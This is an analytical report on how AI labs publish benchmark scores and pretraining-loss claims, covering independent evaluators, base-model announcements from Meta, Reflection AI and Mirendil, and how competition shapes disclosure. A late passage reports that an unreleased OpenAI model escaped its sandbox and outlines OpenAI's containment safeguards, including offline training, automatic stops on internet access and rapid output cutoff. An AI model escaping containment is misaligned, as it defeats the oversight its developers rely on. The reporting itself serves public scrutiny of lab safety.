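Even a developer's own figures can be inconsistent. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that several scores changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with made-up content on an internal test, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%, and OpenAI's page later showed 87.8% again.

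OpenAI replied that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, harness and run. That is easy to believe for FrontierMath, where the published scores fit a test of about 41 questions and Fable's ten-point drop would be four questions. It is less reassuring for the hallucination rate, which was halved by a two-point change. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suggested that OpenAI might be rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers. However, some of the changes helped Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI also told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model and its settings are still changing just before a launch. Chen would like companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

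### Checking a base model

All of these disputes involved finished models, which outsiders can eventually test through a paid interface. Outsiders cannot test the base models behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, and the text on which OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss is also private. Outsiders can look for inconsistencies in the published curves, but they cannot repeat the measurements.

Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight base model. The weights alone of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, fill more than twelve 80-gigabyte chips, and Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large. The tester also needs software that runs the model correctly, and Magic found that it couldn't assume the software did so.

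The tester also has to choose a prompt and a scoring rule. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that a base model called 801-30B-A3B scored differently on the same benchmark depending on the evaluation protocol. The team takes the best score from any protocol, because a single one may underestimate what the model has learned. That is sensible for a lab studying its own model, but an outsider who uses one protocol will tend to get a lower score, and a developer who tries more protocols has more chances to get a high score by luck.

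The same work shows why a faithful copy of a base-model test may still mislead: fine-tuning can change how checkpoints rank. In one group, the checkpoint at step 159,000 ranked first as a base model but third after fine-tuning, while the one at step 210,000 rose from sixth to first.

Outsiders are especially likely to underestimate base models on specialised tasks. Wang and Heckel tried a benchmark in which a model diagnoses patients from their history, examination findings and test results. Scores were low at first but rose to a level comparable to human doctors after practice with the method described above, even though the practice supplied almost no correct answers. Someone who had run only the first test would have greatly underestimated the model's medical knowledge.

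### Who measures independently?

Epoch AI is a non-profit research group, funded mainly by philanthropic grants, that runs its own tests on models and publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. It mostly tests released models but sometimes gets earlier access. *Epoch AI* notes that Epoch and METR both tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release.

Epoch has also taken money from OpenAI, whose models it evaluates. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced o3. BusinessGhana reports that many of the academics who contributed to the test had not been told. The funding doesn't seem to have made Epoch lenient, since Epoch published the lower o3 score a few months later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it gave six models real tasks from its own staff in November 2026, and that none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard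 it expects of employees.

METR is a non-profit funded by donations, and it doesn't charge labs for evaluations. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. For models that aren't yet public, it depends on what each lab agrees to show it.

Artificial Analysis tests models through the interfaces that customers use. It earns money from subscriptions and commissioned work, and its clients include AI developers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions, number of repeats and weight for every test in its index, which is more than many developers disclose.

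ARC Prize accepts donations from AI labs and names its donors. Under its testing policy, donors get no access to private tasks and no say over results, and staff with a financial interest in a lab stay out of decisions about that lab. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release. It can't test everything, and its policy limits each run to $10,000, although all twelve Astra runs in its table cost more than that.

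Academic groups, which depend mostly on research grants, can buy access to finished models, but they need open ones to study training. Spiesberger and colleagues could search for contamination only because Ai2 publishes its data as well as its weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish weights without the data, so the same search isn't possible for their models.

### The case for developers' own tests

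Developers have good reasons to run private tests. OpenAI's internal code was never on the public web, so a model is less likely to have seen it than a popular benchmark. Even ARC Prize's hidden games are less secure in one respect, because testing a closed model means sending them to the company's servers. ARC Prize requires the company not to keep them, but still calls the set "semi-private" because some could leak over time.

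Developers also know how to get the best results from their models. OpenAI was right that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness failed to measure much of what Sol could do. The harness discarded the model's reasoning, and OpenAI says an outside tester's software had done this to a model before. For dangerous abilities, underestimating is a more serious mistake than overestimating, and developers can remove safeguards and use settings that outsiders don't have.

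The drawback is that readers have to trust the developer. Reuel and Hardy complained that Astra's system card barely described the internal hallucination test and didn't even give the number of questions. ARC Prize's handling of Astra is a good compromise because the developer contributed its knowledge of the model, while someone else ran the test on hidden questions and published both results.

### Details that make a score checkable

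A reader who wants to check a reported score needs to know:

- which checkpoint the developer tested, and whether customers can use or download it
- the version of the test, the number of questions, and whether they are public
- the prompt and the scoring rule, including any partial credit, and whether the figure is the best of several protocols
- the harness, tools and reasoning effort, with any limits on time, turns or tokens
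- the number of attempts per question, the number of complete runs, and how much the runs differed
- how the developer looked for test questions in its training data and what it found, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) urges
- the same details for every rival in the table, and an explanation of any figure that changed after publication

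## What happened after labs announced newly pretrained models?

In 2026, claims about base models from Meta, Reflection AI and Mirendil became public before the models had been post-trained. Magic's September announcement also described a model that hadn't been post-trained. Outsiders couldn't repeat the companies' measurements, so the best check on the claims is what happened afterwards.

### Meta's Avocado

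Meta's 2025 model family, Llama 4, came out late and disappointed developers. Meta then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Megan Fu, a product manager in the unit, wrote an internal memo announcing that a model code-named Avocado had finished pretraining. On 4 February, the technology news site The Information reported on Avocado's results, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny*.

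The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* summarises Fu's main claims:

- Avocado beat the best freely available base models.
- In knowledge, visual perception and multilingual performance, it could compete with leading finished models.
- It used computing power ten times as efficiently as Maverick and a hundred times as efficiently as Behemoth, a larger Llama 4 model that Meta never released.

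Base models need post-training least for knowledge, so the second claim is less bold than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already came close to the best finished models on MMLU-Pro. Fu's list of strengths did not include mathematics, programming or agent work, where post-training makes the most difference.

The hundredfold figure partly reflects how inefficient Behemoth was. If both ratios refer to the same level of performance, Behemoth needed ten times as much computation as Maverick to reach it. The Decoder's account of the memo gives no scores and names no rivals from other companies.

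Five weeks later, the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed Avocado from mid-March to May at the earliest. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* reports that in Meta's internal tests, the model was worse at writing, coding and logical reasoning than the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It did better than Gemini 2.5, by then a year old, but worse than Gemini 3.0. Meta's leaders discussed temporarily licensing Gemini. A person familiar with the matter also told Reuters that Avocado's performance fell between those two Gemini models.

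The memo and the test results could both be accurate, because they covered different abilities. But someone who had read only the memo would probably have expected Avocado to do better than it did.

### What Muse Spark showed

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, earlier than the reports had suggested. It was very probably the finished Avocado, since Meta could hardly have pretrained and post-trained another large model in the four weeks after the delay became public. The efficiency claims for the two were also nearly the same. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods and that the company said it could now match Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

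Muse Spark did well in outside tests. It came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Life After Llama*, and a summary on techandbusinessorg.vercel.app gives its score as 52, against 18 for Maverick. Artificial Analysis concluded that Meta had closed the gap to the frontier in a single release, but it also found weaknesses in agent work, according to The Decoder. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Muse Spark scored 1,427, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1,648 and GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. These scores work like chess ratings, so a judge comparing Muse Spark's work with GPT-5.4's would prefer Muse Spark's about one time in five.

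Later versions of Muse Spark did badly on a test of independent research. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, AI agents tried to match the human record for training a small language model quickly. They did this by improving the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model's parameters. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, while Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 closed 8% and 9%. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than both Muse Spark versions. The test is narrow, and the runs differed in length. Fable 5's run lasted almost nine days, while Muse Spark 1.2's had lasted less than one day and was still going.

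None of these results tests Meta's efficiency claim. Muse Spark is a reasoning model and Maverick was not, so much of Muse Spark's 34-point lead over Maverick on the index probably came from post-training. Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture or training data, so outsiders couldn't estimate its training computation. Meta also kept the model's weights private, unlike Llama's. Magic's own tests covered only models with public base weights, so they can't be the source of its statement that Muse Spark is about 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

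On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that, by Meta's own scores, the model trails the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line test described above. That doesn't refute Fu's claim about the best open base models, because stronger ones had come out since February. Muse Spark Open is also a finished reasoning model, so its scores don't measure the base model in the memo.

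Fu was right that Meta had a much better model than Llama 4, but the memo was a poor guide to how Avocado would compare with the leading models at programming and agent work.

### Reflection AI's Beam

Reflection AI, a startup founded by former Google DeepMind researchers and backed by Nvidia, previewed its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October. Beam had already been through reinforcement learning, so its results give some idea of what Reflection can make from a base model. They help in judging the claims Reflection made about Beam 2 in December.

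Constantin (2026) reports in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500. Reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining. At Arcee, by contrast, most of the computing went into pretraining. Beam also got better at web browsing during reinforcement learning, although the training tasks at that stage included no browsing. A test of the base model would not have shown this improvement.

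Reflection's own table put Beam roughly level with GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and well behind two other Chinese models. These are the scores that Pogorelec (2026), in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, gives for Terminal-Bench and for DeepSWE, a software engineering test:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 81.0 | 44.0 |
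| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 74.2 |

The rivals' scores came from the companies Artificial Analysis and DataCurve, so differences of a point or less may come from the test set-up. The set-up is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 30 points on DeepSWE.

Reflection's main selling point was efficiency. It said that Beam matched GLM 5.2 on advanced reasoning with a third to a quarter of the computation, which it estimated with this formula:

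computation per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × average number of tokens written

The formula leaves out the cost of reading the prompt and of relating tokens to one another, and Reflection itself calls the comparison approximate.

Marshall points out that Reflection left DeepSeek out of its chart comparing models' scores with the number of tokens they generated. This is a serious omission because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion active parameters to generate text and Beam uses 23 billion, so by Reflection's formula each Beam token costs about 1.4 times as much. Beam is therefore cheaper per answer only if V4.1 Flash generates more than about 1.4 times as many tokens as Beam. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with V4.1 Flash, but cited only an early remark from Artificial Analysis that Beam looked very token-efficient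 for its level of intelligence.

Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists a standard version, several compressed ones, templates for fine-tuning and tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safeguards. This is far more than Meta provided with Muse Spark in April, and it let outsiders test the finished model.

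### Beam 2 Base

On 7 December, Reflection said that mid-training and post-training of a larger model, Beam 2, were under way. It published a research post on the base model the next day. *Reflection AI Finishes Pretraining Beam 2, an 839-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight Model* (Faisal, 2026) gives the sizes and token counts below. The last row estimates training compute using the rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

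| | Beam | Beam 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 501B / 23B | 839B / 39B |
| Pretraining tokens | 23.8T | 30.7T |
| Estimated pretraining computation | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |

Reflection says Beam 2's recipe is 2.03 times as compute-efficient as Beam's. Since Beam 2 used about 2.2 times as much computation, Reflection would have needed roughly 4.4 times Beam's computation to reach Beam 2's loss with the old recipe. The company attributes the efficiency gain to several changes, including a new optimizer, a revised network design and more careful selection of code.

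Reflection took sensible precautions. It measured bits per byte on private code from five repositories, research papers published after 1 November, and essays, blogs and news published after 14 October. No model trained before those dates could have memorised the papers or the web text. Reflection also discussed how contaminated test text can exaggerate gains and how hard it is to compare models with different tokenizers.

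Reflection also says it forecast Beam 2's final loss to within about 1%, extrapolating 360-fold in training computation from runs that, by the estimate above, used up to about 2 × 10^22 operations. Such a forecast is useful for planning, but a 1% error could be nearly as large as the whole improvement from the new recipe. In Magic's tests, ten times as much computation lowered loss by only 4% to 9%, depending on the text. If Reflection's curves are about as flat, doubling efficiency lowers loss by only 1% to 3%. The 2.03 figure doesn't depend on the forecast, because it compares two models that Reflection had already trained, but curves this flat make its second decimal place doubtful.

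Beam 2 Base also outperformed every other open-weight model that Reflection evaluated, though Faisal doesn't name them. The result is plausible even if one of them was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used about a third more pretraining computation but came out eight months earlier.

As of 9 December, Reflection had not released Beam 2's weights, set a release date or published any benchmark scores for a finished version. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites a report by The Information that Reflection planned to release its larger model in early 2027. Until then, Reflection's own measurements are the only evidence for its claims. Those measurements don't show whether Beam 2 will catch up with DeepSeek at software engineering, because nobody outside Reflection knows how much of Beam's 30-point deficit came from pretraining rather than post-training.

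### Mirendil-Base

Mirendil is a Silicon Valley startup that wants to automate the work of AI researchers. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the company planned to sell this automation as a platform, so that a university biology lab, for example, could build a model without a machine-learning team. Mirendil's October announcement of Mirendil-Base, a base model for code, was therefore also a demonstration of its product.

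Mirendil said that one researcher working with AI agents pretrained the model from scratch in three and a half months, for less than $10 million in computing costs. The details come from 杨 (2026), *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* ("Silicon Valley startup Mirendil proves large-scale pretraining no longer needs a big team"). The agents did over 99% of the programming, debugging and troubleshooting, while the researcher chose the research directions, checked results and stepped in at key decisions. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) also stresses that a person was still in charge.

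The cost is low but not extraordinary for 2026. Magic says its largest run cost about $4 million, and Arcee spent $20 million on four models, including salaries and data. A team of one is much more unusual, but an outside test of the model couldn't confirm that one person built it. Someone would have to examine the project's records and find out how much help the researcher got from colleagues.

Mirendil says it trained its model only on naturally occurring public data, such as GitHub code and web pages, and not on synthetic text or another model's outputs. But GitHub now contains a lot of AI-written code, so the model probably learned from other models' outputs anyway.

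Mirendil tested how well its model predicted code from seven outside repositories that were not in the training data. On average, the model ranked second, behind Kimi K3 and ahead of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model and a 550-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. That is a strong result for such a small project, but the comparison favoured Mirendil because its model specialises in code and the others are general-purpose. With only seven repositories, one or two unusual ones could also have changed the ranking.

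It is also unclear whether all the rivals were base models, since 杨 labels the DeepSeek and Nemotron models as base versions but not Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Post-training often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text because it pushes it towards an assistant's style. If Mirendil tested the post-trained version of GLM-5.3, that version was easier to beat than the base model would have been.

No independent evaluation of Mirendil-Base seems to have appeared by early December. In October, the company said that it would start post-training next and that two larger versions were 80% and 19% of the way through training. It is still unknown whether the model is good at writing software, rather than predicting it.

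### The three cases side by side

| | Avocado | Beam 2 Base | Mirendil-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the claim became public | Press report on an internal memo, February | Company research post, December | Company announcement, October |
| Main claim | Better than the best open base models, 10 times as efficient as Maverick | 2.03 times as efficient as Beam, better than the open models tested | Second on code prediction, built by one researcher for under $10 million in computing |
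| Named comparisons | Maverick and Behemoth | Beam | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nemotron |
| Main gaps | Scores, names of outside rivals | Weights, results from a finished model | Results from a finished model, proof of how the team worked |
| Later evidence | Muse Spark came fourth on an outside index but was weaker at agent work | None by 9 December | None found by early December |

In all three cases, the claims about the base model still depend on the developer's own measurements. Only Avocado has a finished version that outsiders have tested, and those tests couldn't measure its pretraining efficiency. Muse Spark and Beam both performed respectably but trailed the leading models on agent work, which neither loss nor a knowledge test measures.

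These three cases can't show how often such claims prove correct. Two have no outcome yet, and all three were chosen for their publicity, whereas a base model that disappointed its developer would probably never have made the news.

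## How does competition affect what labs announce and when?

Labs choose which base-model results to publish. In the autumn of 2026, they were making those choices as a notable new model came out about once a week.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Developer | New base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Probably |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Probably |
| September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Yes |
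| September to November | GPT-6.1 Sol, then GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | Unknown |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Meta | Unknown |
| 16 October | Beam (weights) | Reflection AI | Yes |
| 1–17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Probably |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Unclear |
| 1–26 November | Gemini 4 series | Google | Unknown |
| 1–26 November | New models | Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Unknown |

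The November ranges come from Kan and colleagues, who listed everything released since they launched their benchmark on 1 November. Fable 5.2 must have been out by 17 November, because OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with it that day.

For the Claude models, "probably" is based on Anthropic's loss chart. The loss fell from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 and again to Fable 5.2, so each of the two later models had either a new base or more pretraining on an old one. GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it "our new frontier model", which could describe the product rather than the base. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a listing in the software directory TrustList, gives its knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026, a little later than GPT-6 Astra's April cutoff. OpenAI could have added the newer text by pretraining again or by training the existing model further.

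Labs have released several models close together in autumn before. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash within 30 days of one another in November and December 2025.

Deadlines can also affect which base model a lab turns into a product. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI built GPT-5 by post-training a smaller model as far as it could, because doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required too much time or too much compute for experiments. If that is right, OpenAI had a base model that was better at predicting text but chose one it could finish post-training by August 2025.

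### Why announce a base model early?

A startup that has just finished pretraining has spent a lot of money and has nothing to sell. A loss curve or a compute multiplier is the first evidence it can show investors that the spending produced results. Publishing one probably helps with hiring too, since researchers want to join a lab whose training runs work. These motives fit Reflection and Mirendil better than OpenAI, which already has products and revenue.

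Any lab has a reason to announce a model early, which is to keep customers from switching. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are open models catching up* (August 2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had taken Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. By then Fireworks, the company that checked Magic's results, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A customer who can easily switch to an open model may wait a few months instead if a better model seems to be coming.

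A large lab can raise expectations without publishing any figures. When GPT-5.5 came out, Pachocki told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Brockman called the model "a beginning point". Outsiders can't easily hold a lab to such promises because they include no measure or date. Pachocki's promise held up reasonably well by his preferred measure, loss, which fell at OpenAI from roughly GPT-4.5's level to 0.761 by November.

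### What a loss figure gives away

Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Rivals can't compare those losses with their own, because the test code is private, but they can learn a lot from how the losses changed over time. OpenAI's chart showed that the company had gained little from pretraining for two years, that pretraining was producing gains again, and that the company already had a better model internally than GPT-6.2 Astra. This would help a rival decide how to divide its computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

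A rival couldn't learn from the chart how to get the same result. The chart would have revealed more if OpenAI had included the computation used for each model, since loss and computation together show how efficient a training recipe is. Magic likewise left out the parameter and token counts behind its own models. Both companies published their results without the figures outsiders would need to calculate how much computation each improvement took.

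Once one lab has published, staying silent also has a downside for its rivals. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanking the company for the figures and adding, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own or explain why loss was a poor metric. Four days later, Kaplan did both. Anthropic may have been planning this anyway, but the timing suggests the pressure helped.

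### Anthropic's redactions

A month earlier, Anthropic had been much less open. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

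METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's capability index implied a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

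Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. The terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

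That reason is believable, since a rival would want to know which uses of AI had sped up Anthropic's research and how much computation each model took. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Scrutiny by other people is most useful for evidence like that. In a 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found the redactions justified on balance.

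The missing evidence matters because people draw large conclusions from the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from it that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, and that by a naive extrapolation AI might be less than a year from fully running its own improvement. Readers who doubt this can't check the internal data for a bottleneck METR missed.

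Competition is a weaker excuse for another omission. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a true figure above two also seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to two, and a rival could hardly have copied anything from an admission of uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low,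 but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and that the committee couldn't have it. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

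Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on the same day. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, had written in November that the unredacted METR report probably contained those losses, though he had no inside information. If Calvin is right, Anthropic withheld the figures in early November because they were too useful to rivals, then released them a month later, after OpenAI had published first.

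### The Bel leak

Labs don't control everything that gets out. On 26 August, an anonymous X account, @synthwavedd, posted that OpenAI had finished pretraining its next-generation model. IT之家's *AI竞赛升温* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, repeated the claims:

- The model's code name was Bel, and it was the direct successor to one called Doug.
- It had more than 10 trillion parameters in total.
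- OpenAI wanted it to be the base model after GPT-6, and possibly one that reached the threshold of artificial general intelligence.
- OpenAI believed that Anthropic had no answer to the coming Astra, mainly for lack of computing power. Anthropic expected OpenAI to have the upper hand for most of the rest of the year and itself to lead again early in 2027.

IT之家 cites no document, no named person and no comment from OpenAI. The article is a translation of the post, so all its claims come from a single source, and they would be no more reliable if other sites repeated them. The report on Meta's Avocado had a much stronger source, an internal memo with a named author.

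OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed Bel since. Astra's release eight days after the post shows only that the account knew or guessed something about the launch schedule. The claim about Anthropic held up less well. Within a week of Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis rated the model level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was already on sale.

The timing of the pretraining claim is possible. Outsiders think a very large run takes three or four months, and a run that began soon after 18 May, when GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge ends, could have finished by 26 August, 100 days later. Bel might therefore be the base of GPT-6.2 Astra, the unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's chart, or neither. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's. That would be surprising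 for a much larger model, so it is weak evidence against Bel being GPT-6.2 Astra's base, though a mixture of experts can be huge in total and still cheap to run.

Readers could infer little from the leaked parameter count even if it were true, because a model with more parameters can take less computation to pretrain, as Trinity Large did compared with K2-V2. The leak doesn't include the loss, the number of active parameters or any benchmark score, so readers can judge almost nothing about how good the model is from it.

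### Does the pace shorten testing?

A lab can release a flagship model every few weeks without testing each one less, because it can develop several at once. If a lab needs six months to train and test a model and starts a new one every ten weeks, it will release one every ten weeks, each after the full six months of work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but that gap alone doesn't show how long the company tested either model.

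The time between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release is a slightly better measure. It was between four and just over five months for GPT-6 Astra and, according to TrustList, 183 days (about six months) for GPT-6.2 Astra, so if anything it grew. But two models from one company are too few to show a trend, and the interval includes pretraining and post-training, so it gives only an upper limit on testing time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic routinely publishes how many days testers had with the final version, which would settle the question.

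Some evidence suggests that the final version arrives very late. People who tried GPT-6.2 Astra before its release complained of unproductive loops, tasks abandoned too early and confusing replies. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements. That may be a fair defence of the product, and it also means that OpenAI was still changing the model after outsiders had tested it. Some of the faults take hours to appear. Willison (2026) quotes a letter to OpenAI from the developer Theo Browne, who had asked the model to make a new level for a video game. After two hours, it stopped to ask which of two obscure file names one of its own helper agents should use.

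Outside evaluators have more trouble keeping up with the pace than labs do, because they have fewer people. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, slightly longer than the gap between OpenAI's two Astra models. Its review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July came out on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had released at least Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

OpenAI, by contrast, said publicly in August that it was slowing both the development and the release of new models because of security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the trigger was an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. It launched GPT-6 Astra 16 days after Heath's report, presumably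 because the model was nearly finished. Six days after the launch, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's unease about racing.

At a staff meeting that month, Altman also raised the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rival labs. OpenAI was limited by computing power as well as safety at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A company with that kind of shortage gives up less by slowing its training.

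On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in an essay that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI." Pausing evaluation as well as training suggests that OpenAI considered even running these models risky. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the essay names no outside verifier. Nobody outside the company can tell how long the pause lasted or how much it hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

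The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence than any of these statements, because OpenAI gave up a flagship release planned for the following month. It shows that testing stopped a launch at least once during a close race. GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later, which could be enough time to retrain an existing base model and test it again, though OpenAI would have had to work quickly.

The sandbox escape showed that testing before release is also only part of the problem. In November, OpenAI described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company trains its models in environments without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A lab in a hurry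 could cut the last weeks of testing but keep these measures, or neglect them while keeping to its testing schedule, and readers couldn't tell which from the release dates.

### How comparisons go stale

A benchmark ranking can become outdated within weeks. When Kan and colleagues launched their benchmark, GDPx, on 1 November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had both overtaken it. Earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis had published an article predicting the decline of Google's Gemini. After the Gemini 4 release, Kan and colleagues wrote, "Clearly we were wrong."

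Rankings published on the same day can also disagree. When GPT-6.2 Astra launched, OpenAI reported that it scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Willison wrote that evening that Astra wasn't scoring quite as high as Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. OpenAI's comparison was complicated by the published Fable result, which left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had been used. Both models were less than three weeks old, so few outsiders had had time to resolve the disagreement.

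Releasing models more often can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a lab's research improves its models by one point a month. If it releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months, or three points, behind its research. If it switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a month. Its public scores gain an extra 2.5 points during the switch, although the research hasn't sped up. Epoch AI checked for this in its work on acceleration by drawing straight lines between record-setting models instead of holding the record flat until the next release, and its main conclusions held up.

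Comparisons in a base-model announcement are more likely to be outdated by the product's release than those in a launch announcement, because the finished product comes later. Reflection compared Beam 2 Base with the open models available in December, but it reportedly plans to release the finished version in early 2027. If releases continue at the autumn's pace, Beam 2 will have different competitors by then.

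## Could limits on AI development be based on pretraining loss?

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal that labs agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan also wants shared measures for pacing the frontier (deliberately slowing the development of the strongest models), but sees three problems with basing a limit on loss.

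### The argument for common limits

Pachocki's case rests on four premises:

1. Loss tracks the general ability that all later training draws on.
2. A lab can measure loss before post-training, when the model has not yet learned to act as an agent.
3. Powerful new abilities will appear as loss keeps falling.
4. Loss may fall faster than researchers learn to understand and monitor the models.

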